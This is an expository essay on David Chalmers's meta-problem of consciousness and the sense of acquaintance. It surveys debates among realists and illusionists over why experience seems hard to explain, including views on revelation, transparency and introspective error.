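# The Meta-Problem of Consciousness and the Sense of Acquaintance

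## What the meta-problem of consciousness asks

The meta-problem of consciousness is the problem of explaining why people think consciousness is hard to explain. David Chalmers named it in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2018). Philosophers of mind have long asked how a brain could give rise to experience. The meta-problem is why that question seems to so many people harder in kind than questions about memory or digestion. An answer would describe what goes on in people who think, for example, that no account of the brain could tell you what pain feels like.

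"Consciousness" here means phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. A mental state is conscious in this sense if being in it feels some way to whoever is in it. Philosophers usually say that "there is something it is like" to be in such a state, a phrase from Thomas Nagel's 1974 essay on the experience of bats. There is something it is like to feel pain or to see a bright red square. On the usual view, there is nothing it is like to believe that Paris is in France while thinking about something else. Most people credit other humans with experience, and probably cats and bats too, but not trees or rocks.

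### The hard problem and the easy problems

In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), Chalmers separated one hard problem of consciousness from a number of easy ones. The easy problems concern functions, meaning causal jobs that a system performs, such as telling stimuli apart, integrating information, focusing attention, and reporting on its own internal states. Scientists explain a function by specifying a neural or computational mechanism that performs it. These problems are easy only by comparison with the hard one. Chalmers guessed that working out the details would take a century or two of difficult work, but cognitive scientists know what form the answers will take.

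The hard problem is why and how physical processes give rise to experience. Chalmers illustrates what sets it apart with the case of the gene. Biologists showed how DNA stores hereditary information and passes it on. Anyone who then complained that they had not explained how DNA is a gene would have misunderstood the word, because being a gene just means doing that job. But someone who has heard a full account of how the brain discriminates, integrates and reports information about colour can still ask why an experience of red comes with this processing, without seeming to have misunderstood anything. Some philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, reply that this further question is an illusion.

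The meta-problem falls on the easy side of this line, even though it concerns the hard problem. Chalmers had already set out the reasoning in his 1990 paper *Consciousness and Cognition*, and summed it up as "Consciousness is mysterious. Claims about consciousness are not." Behaviour is a physical phenomenon, and physical phenomena have physical explanations. When a person says "I'm conscious, and I'm totally baffled by it", the utterance is a piece of behaviour, so cognitive science can in principle explain it as it would any other utterance, by finding the mechanism that produces it.

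Although the meta-problem is called an easy problem, Chalmers hopes that solving it would shed light on the hard problem, because whatever makes people report that experience is inexplicable is presumably closely connected to experience itself. Some expect a solution to dissolve the hard problem altogether, while others expect it only to narrow the range of acceptable answers.

### Problem intuitions

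The meta-problem is to explain what Chalmers calls problem intuitions, which are dispositions to judge or report that consciousness is specially puzzling. He focuses on dispositions rather than reports because he wants to understand the underlying state, which words express fairly superficially. The report "I am feeling pain now" is about consciousness but expresses no problem intuition, because it doesn't suggest that consciousness is puzzling. Such judgments count even when someone reaches them by philosophical argument, but Chalmers concentrates on those that come before any argument, which matter more.

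Chalmers sorts the central intuitions into four classes. Explanatory intuitions are that consciousness is hard to explain. For example, a patient who hears a doctor describe how signals travel from a burnt finger to the brain may still wonder why the burn hurts. Metaphysical intuitions concern what consciousness is. Someone looking at a scan of their own brain may feel sure that the joy they felt that morning is a different sort of thing from the grey tissue in the picture.

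Knowledge intuitions concern what a person can learn only by having an experience. In the standard case, which the philosopher Frank Jackson invented in 1982, a scientist named Mary knows every physical fact about the brain but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, it is natural to think that she learns what seeing red is like. People have a similar thought when they try to describe a colour to a friend who was born blind. Modal intuitions, finally, concern what is possible or conceivable. A child may wonder whether the colour she sees as green looks to her brother the way red looks to her. Philosophers imagine a zombie, a physical duplicate of a person that behaves exactly as the person does but has no experience.

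Chalmers takes the explanatory and metaphysical intuitions to be the most central of the four. He treats some other intuitions as marginal, such as that robots are not conscious or that consciousness is what makes life worth living. One can list an intuition without endorsing it. For example, a philosopher who is certain that Mary learns nothing when she leaves her room can still ask why so many people think she does.

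### The demand for a topic-neutral explanation

Suppose Anna looks at a ripe tomato and says that the redness she experiences could not be anything in her brain. The meta-problem is to explain why she says this. Chalmers requires solutions to be topic-neutral, meaning that they must not mention consciousness or any equivalent notion, such as subjectivity or qualia (the felt qualities of experiences). This rules out the answer that consciousness really is puzzling and Anna has noticed. Anyone who gives that answer has to explain consciousness in order to explain her remark, which turns the easy problem back into the hard one. The answer also assumes that consciousness exists, which some philosophers deny.

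A different answer is that Anna's brain keeps track of its own states with a simplified internal model. The model records which state her visual system is in, but it contains no information about the nerve cells involved. When Anna uses the model to describe what is going on in her, she has nothing physical to report, so she concludes that what she is describing is not physical. This account may be wrong, and its last step needs more work, since people lack information about the workings of many things without thinking them non-physical. But it meets the demand, because its terms (state, model, information) apply to machines as readily as to people, and a psychologist could test it without first settling what experience is.

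Anna's judgment, which is what has to be explained, must also be described without mentioning consciousness. Chalmers, like many others, holds that beliefs about experience depend partly on experience itself. If so, no topic-neutral account could fully explain why her judgment is about consciousness. He offers two solutions. One is to restate the judgment as a claim that something exists, such as "We have special properties that are hard to explain." The other is to explain everything about the judgment except the fact that it concerns consciousness. Anna then judges that she has special first-person knowledge of some X, and that X resists physical explanation. Chalmers calls judgments described this way quasi-phenomenal judgments. Zombies might make them too. Anna's zombie twin would say just what Anna says about the tomato, and a topic-neutral explanation of the twin's words would also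 explain Anna's. For readers who think that even judging requires consciousness, Chalmers further reduces what has to be explained to a propensity to produce certain noises and inscriptions.

One need not be a physicalist to agree to all this, because topic-neutral does not mean physical. Besides physical explanations, Chalmers allows explanations that appeal to how a system represents itself, what it would be rational for the system to conclude, its evolutionary history or its abstract structure. An interactionist dualist believes that a non-physical mind acts on the brain, so that no purely physical explanation of Anna's words can be right. But suppose that Anna's non-physical mind affects her brain by carrying out some computation. A description of the computation then explains her words without mentioning what carries it out. Physicalists, similarly, believe that neurons cause behaviour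 but accept computational explanations of behaviour that don't mention neurons. In the dualist's case the topic-neutral explanation would be good but incomplete, and consciousness would still affect behaviour. Chalmers thinks the same approach is open to panpsychists, who believe that consciousness or something like it is present in the basic constituents of matter. Others believe that consciousness affects behaviour in ways no structural description could capture. To accommodate them, he widens the task to either explaining the intuitions in topic-neutral terms or explaining why nobody can.

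In *Disillusioned*, a commentary on the 2018 article, the physicalist Katalin Balog argues that deleting "consciousness" from the problem intuitions does not delete it from their explanation. She imagines a person who likes carnations of every colour except bright red and who, on seeing a red one, thinks "I don't want this carnation in my house." The thought does not mention colour, but its explanation must, because otherwise it would predict the same reaction to a pink carnation. Balog then compares experience with other states that people can know directly. People know their own thoughts directly, she says, but are much less puzzled by them. She also describes imaginary yogis who can pick out certain of their brain states as directly as we pick out our pains, although there is nothing it is like to be in those states. The yogis have no problem intuitions about them. She concludes that explaining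 why experience puzzles people when these other states do not requires bringing in either consciousness itself or acquaintance, a direct awareness of a thing that does not depend on inference or description.

The carnation example does show that an explanation must single out experience and not predict puzzlement everywhere. It does not show that the explanation must refer to experience to do so. One could explain the reaction to the red carnation by the light its petals reflect, without using the word "red". Similarly, the yogis differ from us in what they say, and something in the way their minds work must produce that difference. Balog grants that a complete physical description of the brain would in principle explain the intuitions, or at least their neural counterparts. But she objects that such an explanation would be about nerve cells, when the question was about judgments. The disagreement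 is therefore over whether the difference between pain and the yogis' states shows up at a level of description above the neurons that still makes no reference to experience. Chalmers hopes that it does. His leading candidate for what sets experience apart is the sense of acquaintance, the impression that our experiences are directly present to us and show us their full nature. Balog thinks no topic-neutral account can supply this.

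### Realism, illusionism and the illusion problem

This neutrality lets people who disagree about whether consciousness exists work on the same question. Realism is the view that phenomenal consciousness exists. Some realists, like Balog, are physicalists, while others, like Chalmers, hold that experience is something over and above the physical. Strong illusionism is the view that phenomenal consciousness does not exist but only seems to. Chalmers argues that a consistent strong illusionist should deny that anyone feels pain. On this view, the brain registers the body's state, evaluates it negatively and prepares to change it, and a misleading model of the brain's own activity makes it seem that there is also a feeling.

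Weak illusionists say that phenomenal consciousness exists but lacks some of the features it seems to have. A modest form of this view is hard to deny. Visual experience seems detailed to the edge of the visual field, and Chalmers agrees that it is not. A more ambitious weak illusionist says that experience seems non-physical but is physical. Chalmers answers that this does not solve the hard problem, because a person who becomes convinced that pain is a physical process still has no explanation of why it feels like anything. He and the philosopher Keith Frankish, a leading illusionist, agree that only strong illusionism could make the problem go away.

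Frankish named the task of explaining how the illusion of consciousness comes about the "illusion problem". (He had been calling it the magic problem until Chalmers suggested the change.) It is close to the meta-problem, but it also assumes that realism about consciousness is false. For example, the meta-problem is to explain why Anna thinks her experience could not be physical, while the illusion problem is to explain how her brain gives her the false impression that she has experiences. A realist can therefore work on the first problem but has to reject the second.

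Frankish and Chalmers also disagree about whether anything would remain to explain once we had explained all our intuitions about consciousness in topic-neutral terms. In a 2019 abstract reproduced in Closer To Truth's *Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Frankish says that nothing would, and that the meta-problem simply is the problem of consciousness. Chalmers believes that consciousness itself would remain. Even so, he has more sympathy with illusionism than with most other materialist views, and has said that he would be an illusionist if he were a materialist.

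### History

Philosophers offered diagnoses of this kind long before the problem had a name. Thomas Hobbes argued in *De Corpore* (1655) that certain metaphysicians saw that one can consider thinking without considering the body, and wrongly concluded that thinking needs no body. Immanuel Kant, in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), traced the conviction that the self is a simple substance to what he called a transcendental illusion. In 1956 U.T. Place, an early defender of the view that consciousness is a brain process, accused his opponents of a "phenomenological fallacy", the mistake of supposing that a person who describes how things look is describing objects on a sort of inner cinema screen. In 1968 David Armstrong compared the dualist's mistake to a stage illusion.

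These writers were explaining what they took to be errors. Chalmers, by contrast, thinks the hard problem is genuine, and it bothered him how easily one might explain his saying so. In his first serious article on consciousness, from 1987, he argued that almost any intelligent machine would say that it was conscious and be puzzled by the fact, and that a convincing theory must therefore grant consciousness to machines. He wrote the 1990 paper as a graduate student at Indiana. His online list of his work, *papers on consciousness*, describes it as a paper on the meta-problem "without using that expression". In a footnote to the paper, one computer cannot account for its strange feeling of having thoughts of its own, and another admits to leaning towards dualism.

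The 1990 paper mainly proposes a "Coherence Test". Chalmers wrote that a finished theory of mind must explain both why we are conscious and why we claim to be, and that the two explanations must fit together. Otherwise, our statements about consciousness would match the facts only by coincidence, at best. He was never happy enough with the paper to publish it, but he included a successor to its positive theory in his book *The Conscious Mind* (1996).

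The 2018 article appeared in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. Much of it is a critical survey of existing proposals. Chalmers remarks that people had often made these proposals without acknowledging any other work on the subject. The journal then published 39 commentaries. By Chalmers's count, about half discussed possible solutions, and the rest were split evenly between how widely people share the intuitions and whether explaining them would support illusionism. He answered each group in a separate 2020 article: *How can we solve the meta-problem of consciousness?*, *Is the hard problem of consciousness universal?* and *Debunking arguments for illusionism about consciousness*.

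## Why explaining the sense of acquaintance is treated as the key task

Philosophers take the notion of acquaintance mainly from Bertrand Russell. In *Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description*, a chapter of *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Russell considers what he knows when he looks at and touches his table. He is directly aware of its colour, shape and hardness as they appear to him, which he calls sense-data. He does not infer them from anything, and he can be aware of them without knowing any truths about them. Russell calls this direct awareness acquaintance. He knows the table itself only by description, as the physical object that causes these sense-data. He thinks that one can doubt without absurdity that the table exists, but that nobody can doubt the sense-data.

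He also thought that acquaintance leaves nothing out. Someone could tell him that the shade in front of him was brown, or rather dark, but he would not know the colour itself any better, because he already knew it "perfectly and completely". He thought we are also acquainted with much of what goes on in our own minds. When he sees the sun, he may be acquainted with his seeing it, and likewise with his wanting food or feeling pleasure or pain.

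Criticisms by Ludwig Wittgenstein and Wilfrid Sellars in the 1950s made many English-speaking philosophers suspicious of the idea of acquaintance, but it has since come back into fashion. Thomas Raleigh, in *The Recent Renaissance Of Acquaintance*, lists five claims that Russell made about acquaintance and judges that most of its recent defenders would reject at least one. They still hold that acquaintance is a conscious relation to a thing, different in kind from having a true thought about it. The relation holds only to things that exist, so one can think about one's fairy godmother but not be acquainted with her. Shabasson notes in *Having Experience and Knowing Experience* (2024) that many realists about consciousness say we know our own experiences by acquaintance.

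### Acquaintance, revelation and the sense of both

Acquaintance is a relation between a person and something the person is aware of. The revelation thesis is that introspection shows us the full nature of our experiences. Russell's remark about knowing a colour perfectly and completely comes close to this thesis. But one can believe in acquaintance and reject revelation. According to Raleigh, Russell had dropped the claim of completeness by 1921 because he had come to identify sense-data with the ultimate constituents of the physical world, which could have qualities that nobody perceives.

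In *Renewed Acquaintance*, Brie Gertler defends a modern theory of acquaintance that takes no position on revelation. She asks readers to pinch themselves gently and attend to the sensation. She argues that some of the judgments they can then make are tied directly to the sensation by more than a causal link. The justification for such a judgment depends only on the person's conscious states at the time, and it is stronger than the justification for any judgment about the outside world. None of this implies that the person knows everything about what the sensation is.

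The sense of acquaintance differs from acquaintance itself because it is an impression, and an impression can be false. A person has this sense if her toothache seems to be directly present to her and seems to show her what it is, whether or not these impressions are accurate. In *Certainty and our sense of acquaintance with experiences*, the illusionist philosopher François Kammerer points out that one could therefore explain acquaintance without explaining the sense of it, or vice versa.

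Suppose neuroscientists discovered that the brain activity underlying a toothache is literally part of the judgment "I have a toothache". A physicalist might reasonably call that acquaintance, but it would not explain why the sufferer has the impression of being in direct contact with her pain. A judgment can have a part without representing that it does, just as someone can write a sentence in blue ink without writing that the ink is blue. Conversely, someone who thinks that nobody is acquainted with anything could still explain why people think they are. A psychologist can similarly give a complete explanation of why a passenger in a stationary train feels it start to move when the train alongside pulls out, without supposing that the passenger's train moved.

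Solving the meta-problem requires explaining the impression of acquaintance. A theory of acquaintance itself may help, but only if it explains how acquaintance affects what people judge and say.

### How Chalmers arrives at the sense of acquaintance

Chalmers reaches this conclusion by trying simpler explanations of why consciousness seems puzzling and finding that they would apply equally well to beliefs. He imagines designing a robot that perceives the world, acts on it and talks. Such a robot would need representations of its own states. If it judges that it is in danger, for example, it will be useful for it to represent that judgment. Chalmers has occasionally heard people suggest that any system with a model of itself would inevitably find its own mind puzzling. But people also represent their own beliefs. A person with a headache who believes that Paris is in France can report both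 the headache and the belief, but the headache is the one that seems hard to fit into a description of the brain. Belief raises philosophical problems too, but they do not provoke the same acute puzzlement.

Consciousness may seem mysterious because we think about experiences and brains with separate sets of concepts. Nagel suggested a version of this in his essay on bats. We imagine a brain state by imagining perceiving it, and we imagine a pain by putting ourselves into a state that resembles it. Because we can do one without the other, it seems possible for the brain state to occur without the pain. Chalmers thinks there is something in this, but he answers that our concept of belief seems just as independent of our physical concepts. Nobody can work out from the idea of a firing neuron alone that its owner thinks Paris is in France. The proposal doesn't explain why our minds seem to contain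 special qualities. He makes a similar complaint about the suggestion that we pick out experiences just by recognising them when they recur. People can learn to recognise a type of cactus this way without finding it mysterious.

A more promising idea is that we seem to know our experiences immediately. Suppose a computer with a camera reports a green object in front of it. If someone asks for its reasons, it might reply that it is representing a green object. If asked for its reasons for saying that, it may have none to give, because it has no access to the processes that put it in that state. A system that needs reasons for its claims would naturally treat being in this state as basic evidence. This idea was central to Chalmers's own solutions in 1990 and 1996. But people also know what they believe without consulting further evidence. In 2000, the philosopher Andy Clark tried to separate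 the two cases by pointing out that in perception we also have direct access to which sense we are using, such as sight rather than smell. Chalmers replies that we have equally direct access to whether we believe something or merely want it. He sees no reason why one kind of access should produce so much more puzzlement than the other.

He then suggests that the difference lies in the sense of acquaintance. We have the impression of being directly acquainted with our experiences and their objects, but arguably have no such impression about our beliefs. If so, he says, one could argue that the sense of acquaintance, rather than immediate knowledge in general, plays the central role in generating our puzzlement. He divides it into a sense of presentation, in which an experience seems immediately present to us, and a sense of revelation, in which introspection seems to show us the experience's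 full nature. Both still need to be explained. Later in the article he considers the proposal that introspection represents awareness as a simple relation between a person and a quality. The comparison with belief also raises a problem for this proposal, and he says that appealing to the sense of acquaintance is perhaps the most promising response.

Chalmers states this conditionally. Kammerer is firmer, and treats the sense of acquaintance as particularly crucial in creating and sustaining the impression of a hard problem. Chalmers's 2020 reply to his commentators gives Kammerer's view some support. In the opening, quoted by Closer To Truth, Chalmers counts about fifteen solutions he had considered and seven he favours as elements of an answer. The seven include self-models, independent concepts and immediate knowledge, but not the sense of acquaintance as a separate item. Elsewhere in the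 reply, however, in a passage Kammerer quotes, Chalmers names the most promising strategies. One is the view that perceptual systems are built to be certain about their own experiences, which Kammerer interprets as an attempt to explain the sense of acquaintance. Another is Kammerer's own theory, which starts from how people conceive of evidence.

The argument depends on the premise that beliefs lack this sense. That is less obvious than it looks, because Russell counted thoughts and desires, as well as pains, among the things we are acquainted with. Kammerer contrasts experiences with dispositional states, such as the belief about Paris that a person has even while asleep. That contrast is clear, but thoughts passing through someone's mind are harder to classify. Some people say that thinking has an experience of its own, beyond any words or images that come with it. Chalmers answers that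 this intuition is less common and less striking than the intuitions about sensation, and that people do not obviously have such an experience every time they introspect a belief.

An explanation of the difference between pains and background beliefs has to be topic-neutral, which means it has to identify, without mentioning feeling, something the mind does with pains but not with background beliefs. A realist's answer that pains are simply felt and background beliefs are not may be true, but it doesn't meet this requirement. Saying that people have a sense of acquaintance with their pains but not with their background beliefs describes the difference more precisely but doesn't yet explain it. Chalmers acknowledges that his account as a whole is in some respects closer to a description of what needs explaining than to an explanation.

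Some accounts of the puzzle do not appeal to acquaintance. *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025) traces it to our drive to be understood. Raw experience is far too rich to convey fully to another person, in words or any other external form. Yet we expect that someone could understand us perfectly, so every explanation of how an experience feels disappoints us. This may well be part of why descriptions of experience seem inadequate. But no description captures everything about a forest either, and few people conclude that the forest is not physical. The experiences that philosophers find puzzling are also often very simple, such as seeing a plain patch of red, whereas an account based on richness would predict that simple experiences puzzle us least.

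### What presentation and revelation each explain

The sense of revelation could explain why experience seems irreducible to anything physical. Anna's brain's model of itself may leave out nerve cells, but that omission alone would not explain why she thinks her experience of red is non-physical. Chalmers gives the example of a computer user who has no idea how the machine carries out its processes but still takes them to be physical. If Anna has the sense of revelation, she takes introspection to show her everything about what her experience is. Since it shows her nothing about nerve cells, she can then validly conclude that they are no part of it. The computer user draws no such conclusion because she does not suppose that the screen shows her everything about the machine.

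Philosophers on both sides of the debate over materialism have given revelation this role. Chalmers cites Philip Goff as one of many opponents of materialism who have traced their rejection of it to a revelation thesis, and David Lewis as one of many materialists who have identified such a thesis as the central intuition they need to reject. Kammerer agrees that introspection seems to conflict with the claim that an experience is nothing more than a physical process, but says this troubles us only because we assume that experience really has the nature that introspection presents. The agreement between Goff and Lewis is good evidence that revelation matters in the philosophical arguments, but weaker evidence about people who have never met those arguments and may never have asked whether introspection shows them the whole nature of anything.

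The sense of presentation, which Kammerer describes as the impression that our experiences are "present in person", could explain why experience seems undeniable. Kammerer thinks that without it we would resist strong illusionism far less. As it is, most people find the claim that nobody has ever felt pain absurd.

The sense of presentation and the sense of revelation could each occur without the other. Someone with a stone in her shoe is sure it is there but would happily let a geologist tell her what it is made of. A person with only the sense of presentation might likewise be certain that she was in pain but open to learning that pain is a pattern of neural activity. A geometer may think he knows the whole nature of a perfect circle while doubting that any exist. A person with only the sense of revelation might similarly think of experiences as things whose nature would be plain if they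 existed, and she could find strong illusionism quite easy to consider.

Chalmers compares experience with colour to show how unusual the resistance to illusionism is. The redness of a tomato looks like a simple quality spread over its surface. Physicists find that the surface reflects some wavelengths of light more than others, but they find nothing that resembles redness as it looks. Chalmers has long thought that vision misleads us here. His summary of a 2006 article, "Perception and the Fall from Eden", on his list of *papers on consciousness* describes perceptual experience as representing simple properties that nothing in the world may have.

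Vision plausibly works like this because the visual system has little information about the physics of surfaces but needs to record which objects look alike. It can do this efficiently by giving each surface a position on red–green, blue–yellow and brightness scales. Because these scales are independent of other physical dimensions, such as the spatial ones, the qualities they mark seem irreducible to anything physical. The method doesn't require these qualities to exist, and the philosopher Richard Hall calls them "dummy properties".

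A student who hears in a lecture that tomatoes lack the redness they appear to have may be surprised, but like most people she can accept it. If the lecturer adds that she has never had an experience of red either, she will probably think he is confused. Kammerer coined the name "illusion meta-problem" for the task of explaining why illusionism is so hard to accept. Chalmers calls it the resistance problem and uses it to test explanations of consciousness modelled on the explanation of colour. If introspection attributes dummy properties to mental states as vision does to surfaces, people should be able to give up the illusion about experience as readily as the illusion about colour.

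### The objection from transparency

All this assumes that people have a sense of acquaintance with their experiences. Gilbert Harman and Michael Tye have argued that experience is transparent: when we introspect, we find only the qualities of objects, not qualities of the experience itself. If Anna tries to attend to her experience of the tomato, she ends up attending to the tomato's colour and shape. On one reading of this view, nobody has a sense of acquaintance with the qualities of experiences, because nobody seems to find any such qualities. The fact that many philosophers think experience is transparent would then be evidence against the sense being widespread.

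Kammerer replies that even if experience is transparent, people may still feel acquainted with something. Redness seems immediately present to Anna, although she takes it to be a quality of the tomato. She may also feel acquainted with her experience, as the act of being aware of redness rather than as something with a special quality of its own. Chalmers describes experience similarly. On his account, experiencing green seems to involve being aware of greenness, the same quality that vision attributes to leaves, and we seem to be acquainted with both the greenness and our awareness of it.

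The reply shows that transparency leaves room for a sense of acquaintance, but the comparison with colour creates a new difficulty. If the redness of the tomato seems immediately present to Anna, then immediate presence cannot be enough to make something seem undeniable, because people find it fairly easy to give up the belief that tomatoes are red. They refuse to give up the belief that they are aware of red, or that it looks to them as if something is red. So a defender of transparency who wants to explain the resistance to illusionism must say why the awareness seems harder to deny than the quality. Chalmers must explain this too, since he thinks that we seem to be acquainted with both.

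The philosopher Alex Byrne argues from transparency to the more radical conclusion that introspection gives us no access to the nature of experience, so there is a hard problem about colour but none about consciousness. Chalmers answers that the qualities were never the core of the hard problem. Even if redness belongs to the tomato, or to nothing at all, we can still ask why perceptual processes come with any experience of it. Byrne could say that this question rests on the same mistake. But many people who accept that experience is transparent still ask it, and the meta-problem is to explain why. Byrne's objection therefore changes how we describe what seems present to us, but we still need to explain the impression.

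### Seven requirements for an explanation

Chalmers and Kammerer each state conditions that a good explanation should meet. Some of Chalmers's conditions concern problem intuitions in general, but they apply naturally to the sense of acquaintance. Combining the two sets gives seven requirements, several of which philosophers dispute.

1. The explanation must be topic-neutral. This is Chalmers's condition on the meta-problem as a whole, although he allows realists to relax it when they are developing their own theories of consciousness. Balog doubts that any explanation can meet it.

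2. It must cover both presentation and revelation. Chalmers distinguishes them and says that both still need explaining. A theory of why people are certain that they are in pain, for example, might not explain why they think that introspection shows them what pain is. Someone who thought that only one of the two impressions was common would ask for less.

3. It must separate experience from belief. Chalmers uses this test against one proposal after another, and it does more than any other to eliminate explanations that sound plausible at first. The uncertain part is where conscious thoughts belong. A person who finds a passing thought as puzzling as a headache would reject the contrast, or would draw it between conscious thoughts and background beliefs.

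4. It must explain why people find it harder to deny that they have experiences than to deny that objects have colours as we see them. The demand to explain the resistance comes from Kammerer, and the comparison with colour from Chalmers. Realists may reply that denying experience is hard because experience is obviously real. That answer breaks the rule of topic-neutrality, and illusionists cannot accept it anyway.

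5. It must explain why the sense of acquaintance survives reflection. Kammerer argues that if the sense came from a faulty inference, people should be able to lose it by correcting their reasoning, as a customer who has added up a bill wrongly stops believing the total once she checks it. He thinks the sense is not like that. It would then resemble a visual illusion in which two equal lines go on looking unequal after one has measured them. This is one of the most contested requirements, because it would rule out a whole family of theories. Derk Pereboom, who holds one of them, has published a reply to Kammerer. The evidence for it is also thin, since it consists mostly of philosophers' reports that their own intuitions persist.

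6. It must say why evolution, or a sensible designer, would produce a mind with this sense. Chalmers wants to know how the systems that produce our intuitions came to exist and what function they served, if any. The sense need not be useful in itself. It could be a side effect of something useful, as the apparent simplicity of colours may be. Anyone who thinks that the intuitions come from the influence of Descartes, or from quirks of the English language, will look for a cultural history instead. Chalmers accepts that culture shapes the intuitions but suspects that their basis runs deeper.

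7. It must allow for people who lack the sense. Chalmers says that a fully adequate solution should explain why problem intuitions are widely shared, if they are, and also why they are not universal, if they are not. Some philosophers reject every one of them on reflection. Elizabeth Irvine, who thinks that scientists should stop using the concept of consciousness, wrote her commentary on Chalmers's article about who the "we" are in "why we think that there is a problem of consciousness". Kammerer sets this debate aside and assumes that the intuitions are at least widespread.

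The fifth and seventh requirements are difficult to meet together. The more firmly a theory ties the sense of acquaintance to the basic design of the mind, the better it explains why the sense survives reflection, but the harder it becomes to explain why some people say they have never had it. Chalmers suggests that mechanisms common to nearly all humans combine with culture, language and theory, which vary. Someone who denies that experience is puzzling may then have the intuition but have stronger reasons to overrule it. He adds that this is not obviously true of all such people. If a few people do lack the sense, a theory that makes it inescapable must explain how their minds differ.

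## Explanations from the limits and simplifications of introspection

A person with a toothache can tell that it throbs and is getting worse, but however closely she attends to it, she will not find out which nerve cells are active. Introspection gives us no access to the physical mechanisms underlying our mental states, which philosophers call introspective opacity. Many attempts to explain why consciousness puzzles people start from this fact. Some philosophers think people draw a mistaken conclusion from what introspection leaves out. Others think the brain represents its own states in a simplified way and people take that representation to be accurate.

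### The headless woman and the user illusion

David Armstrong's classic example compares introspection to a stage trick. A performer covers a woman's head with a black cloth in front of a black backdrop, and she looks headless to the audience. As Chalmers describes the mistake, the spectators fail to see a head but take themselves to see that there isn't one. Armstrong suggested that we similarly fail to introspect that consciousness is a brain process, and so seem to introspect that it isn't one.

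Chalmers objects that people do not usually make this move. In a crowded theatre, one person's head often hides another's, and nobody thinks the second person is headless. The woman in the trick looks headless presumably because there is an unbroken stretch of black where her head should be. Armstrong's account needs something in introspection that plays the same role as that backdrop.

The sense of revelation could be that counterpart, because people who assume that introspection shows them everything about an experience will conclude that the experience involves no nerve cells if introspection doesn't show them any. Liu (2021), in *Revelation and the Intuition of Dualism*, argues that this assumption is part of our ordinary, implicit conception of experience, and that it explains why dualism seems right to people. But if Armstrong's account relies on the sense of revelation, it can't also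 explain that sense.

*Certainty and our sense of acquaintance with experiences* describes a version that avoids the circle, in which people draw a false conclusion about introspection itself. They can tell what state they are in, but they learn nothing about what the state is made of or how they came to know about it. They conclude that their access is direct because they notice no intermediate steps, and that it is complete because they notice no gaps. Similarly, someone who receives a letter without its last page will assume that she has the whole letter if the page before ends with a full stop. This version at least addresses both halves of the sense of acquaintance, since apparent directness corresponds to presentation and apparent completeness to revelation.

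Kammerer attributes a view of this kind to Daniel Dennett, who calls consciousness a "user illusion". The term comes from computing, where icons of documents and folders let users organise their work without knowing anything about circuits, though nothing inside the machine looks like a document or a folder. Dennett thinks our view of our own minds is useful and simplified in the same way. But the comparison does not explain the resistance to illusionism, because computer users readily accept that there are no little folders inside the machine, while few people accept as readily that they have no experiences.

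### Whether anyone can check introspection

Derk Pereboom's "qualitative inaccuracy hypothesis" is that introspection systematically represents our experiences as having a qualitative nature that they lack. He defends this as an open possibility without quite endorsing it. Kammerer, in *Can you believe it?*, describes how Pereboom explains people's resistance to the idea. When an optical illusion makes two equal lines look unequal, we can check with a ruler. Pereboom says we have at best very limited ways of checking what introspection represents, except by introspecting again. We therefore rarely, if ever, find an error in it, and we come to think that it can't be wrong.

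Pereboom also argues that introspective error is less strange than it sounds. He borrows a story that Christopher Hill got from Rogers Albritton. Members of a college fraternity show a new student a razor, blindfold him and tell him they are about to cut his throat. They then touch his throat with an icicle. For a second he believes he feels pain, although he feels only cold.

Kammerer replies that the story shows only that people can misjudge their experiences. Someone who expects a yellow table may carelessly judge a white one to be yellow even though it looks white to her. Under a yellow lamp, the table really would look yellow, and careful attention would not help. The student's mistake seems to be careless. The story would support Pereboom only if everything appeared to the student exactly as if he were in pain, however carefully he attended, although he was not. Kammerer thinks most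 people who heard this version would say the student was in pain for a moment.

He uses another thought experiment against the claim that a lack of independent checks explains the resistance. Suppose a successful new theory in physics predicts "epsilon particles", and building a detector for them takes all the gold on Earth. Only one detector can exist, so nobody can check its readings against another's. Physicists would still find it easy to suppose that the detector was faulty, since somebody might have assembled it wrongly or the theory behind it might be false.

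The philosopher Joseph Levine suggested to Kammerer that this is easy to suppose only because we know how physical instruments go wrong, whereas we have no real idea how introspection works. Kammerer answers by imagining a second detector, left behind by alien visitors. Humans can switch it on, but they do not know how it works or what sort of thing it detects, and the visitors have said that their science is too different from ours to count as physics. Researchers who relied on this detector could still wonder whether it was broken.

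These cases show that something can be impossible to check, and even deeply mysterious, without seeming infallible. They are less decisive against a view that combines Pereboom's idea with Dennett's. A physicist reading a dial knows that the reading is distinct from the particle, but people who introspect do not seem to notice any reading between them and their pain. If they don't realise that they are using an instrument, they may find it much harder to imagine that the instrument is wrong. The combined view would still have to explain why introspection goes unnoticed, and why it does so for pains more than for background beliefs.

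Pereboom's premise that we can hardly check introspection is also open to dispute. Mckilliam (2025), in *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science*, argues that scientists can detect introspective errors in much the way they learned to correct the sense of touch. People first trusted thermometers because the readings agreed with how hot or cold things felt, and the best explanation of this agreement was that both responded to temperature. Once people accepted that, they could trust a thermometer over touch in a particular case. If one bucket of water feels colder than another but the thermometer gives the same reading for both, and nobody can find anything wrong with the thermometer, the most likely explanation is that the sense of touch is wrong.

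Mckilliam applies this reasoning to mental imagery. Some people, known as aphantasics, report that they see nothing in their mind's eye. Psychologists have found physical differences that go with these reports. If an experimenter shows a red grid to one eye and a green grid to the other, the viewer sees the two grids alternately. Most people are more likely to see green first if they imagine the green grid beforehand, but in a 2018 experiment by Rebecca Keogh and Joel Pearson this effect was almost absent in aphantasics. The same group later found that aphantasics' skin responds normally to frightening pictures but much less than normal to frightening stories. In a 2022 study, aphantasics' pupils did not react to the brightness of things they tried to imagine.

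If a woman reports vivid imagery but shows none of these three effects, and the experimenters can find no fault in their tests, Mckilliam thinks they could reasonably conclude that she is wrong about her own experience. A man who denies having imagery but shows all three effects is a harder case, because he might be wrong or he might have unconscious imagery. Mckilliam proposes to find out which by looking for a third group of people, whose brains and behaviour differ from those of both aphantasics and people with ordinary imagery. Some evidence fits less neatly, as one study found that people with weak imagery, like everyone else, take longer to mentally rotate a shape the further they have to turn it.

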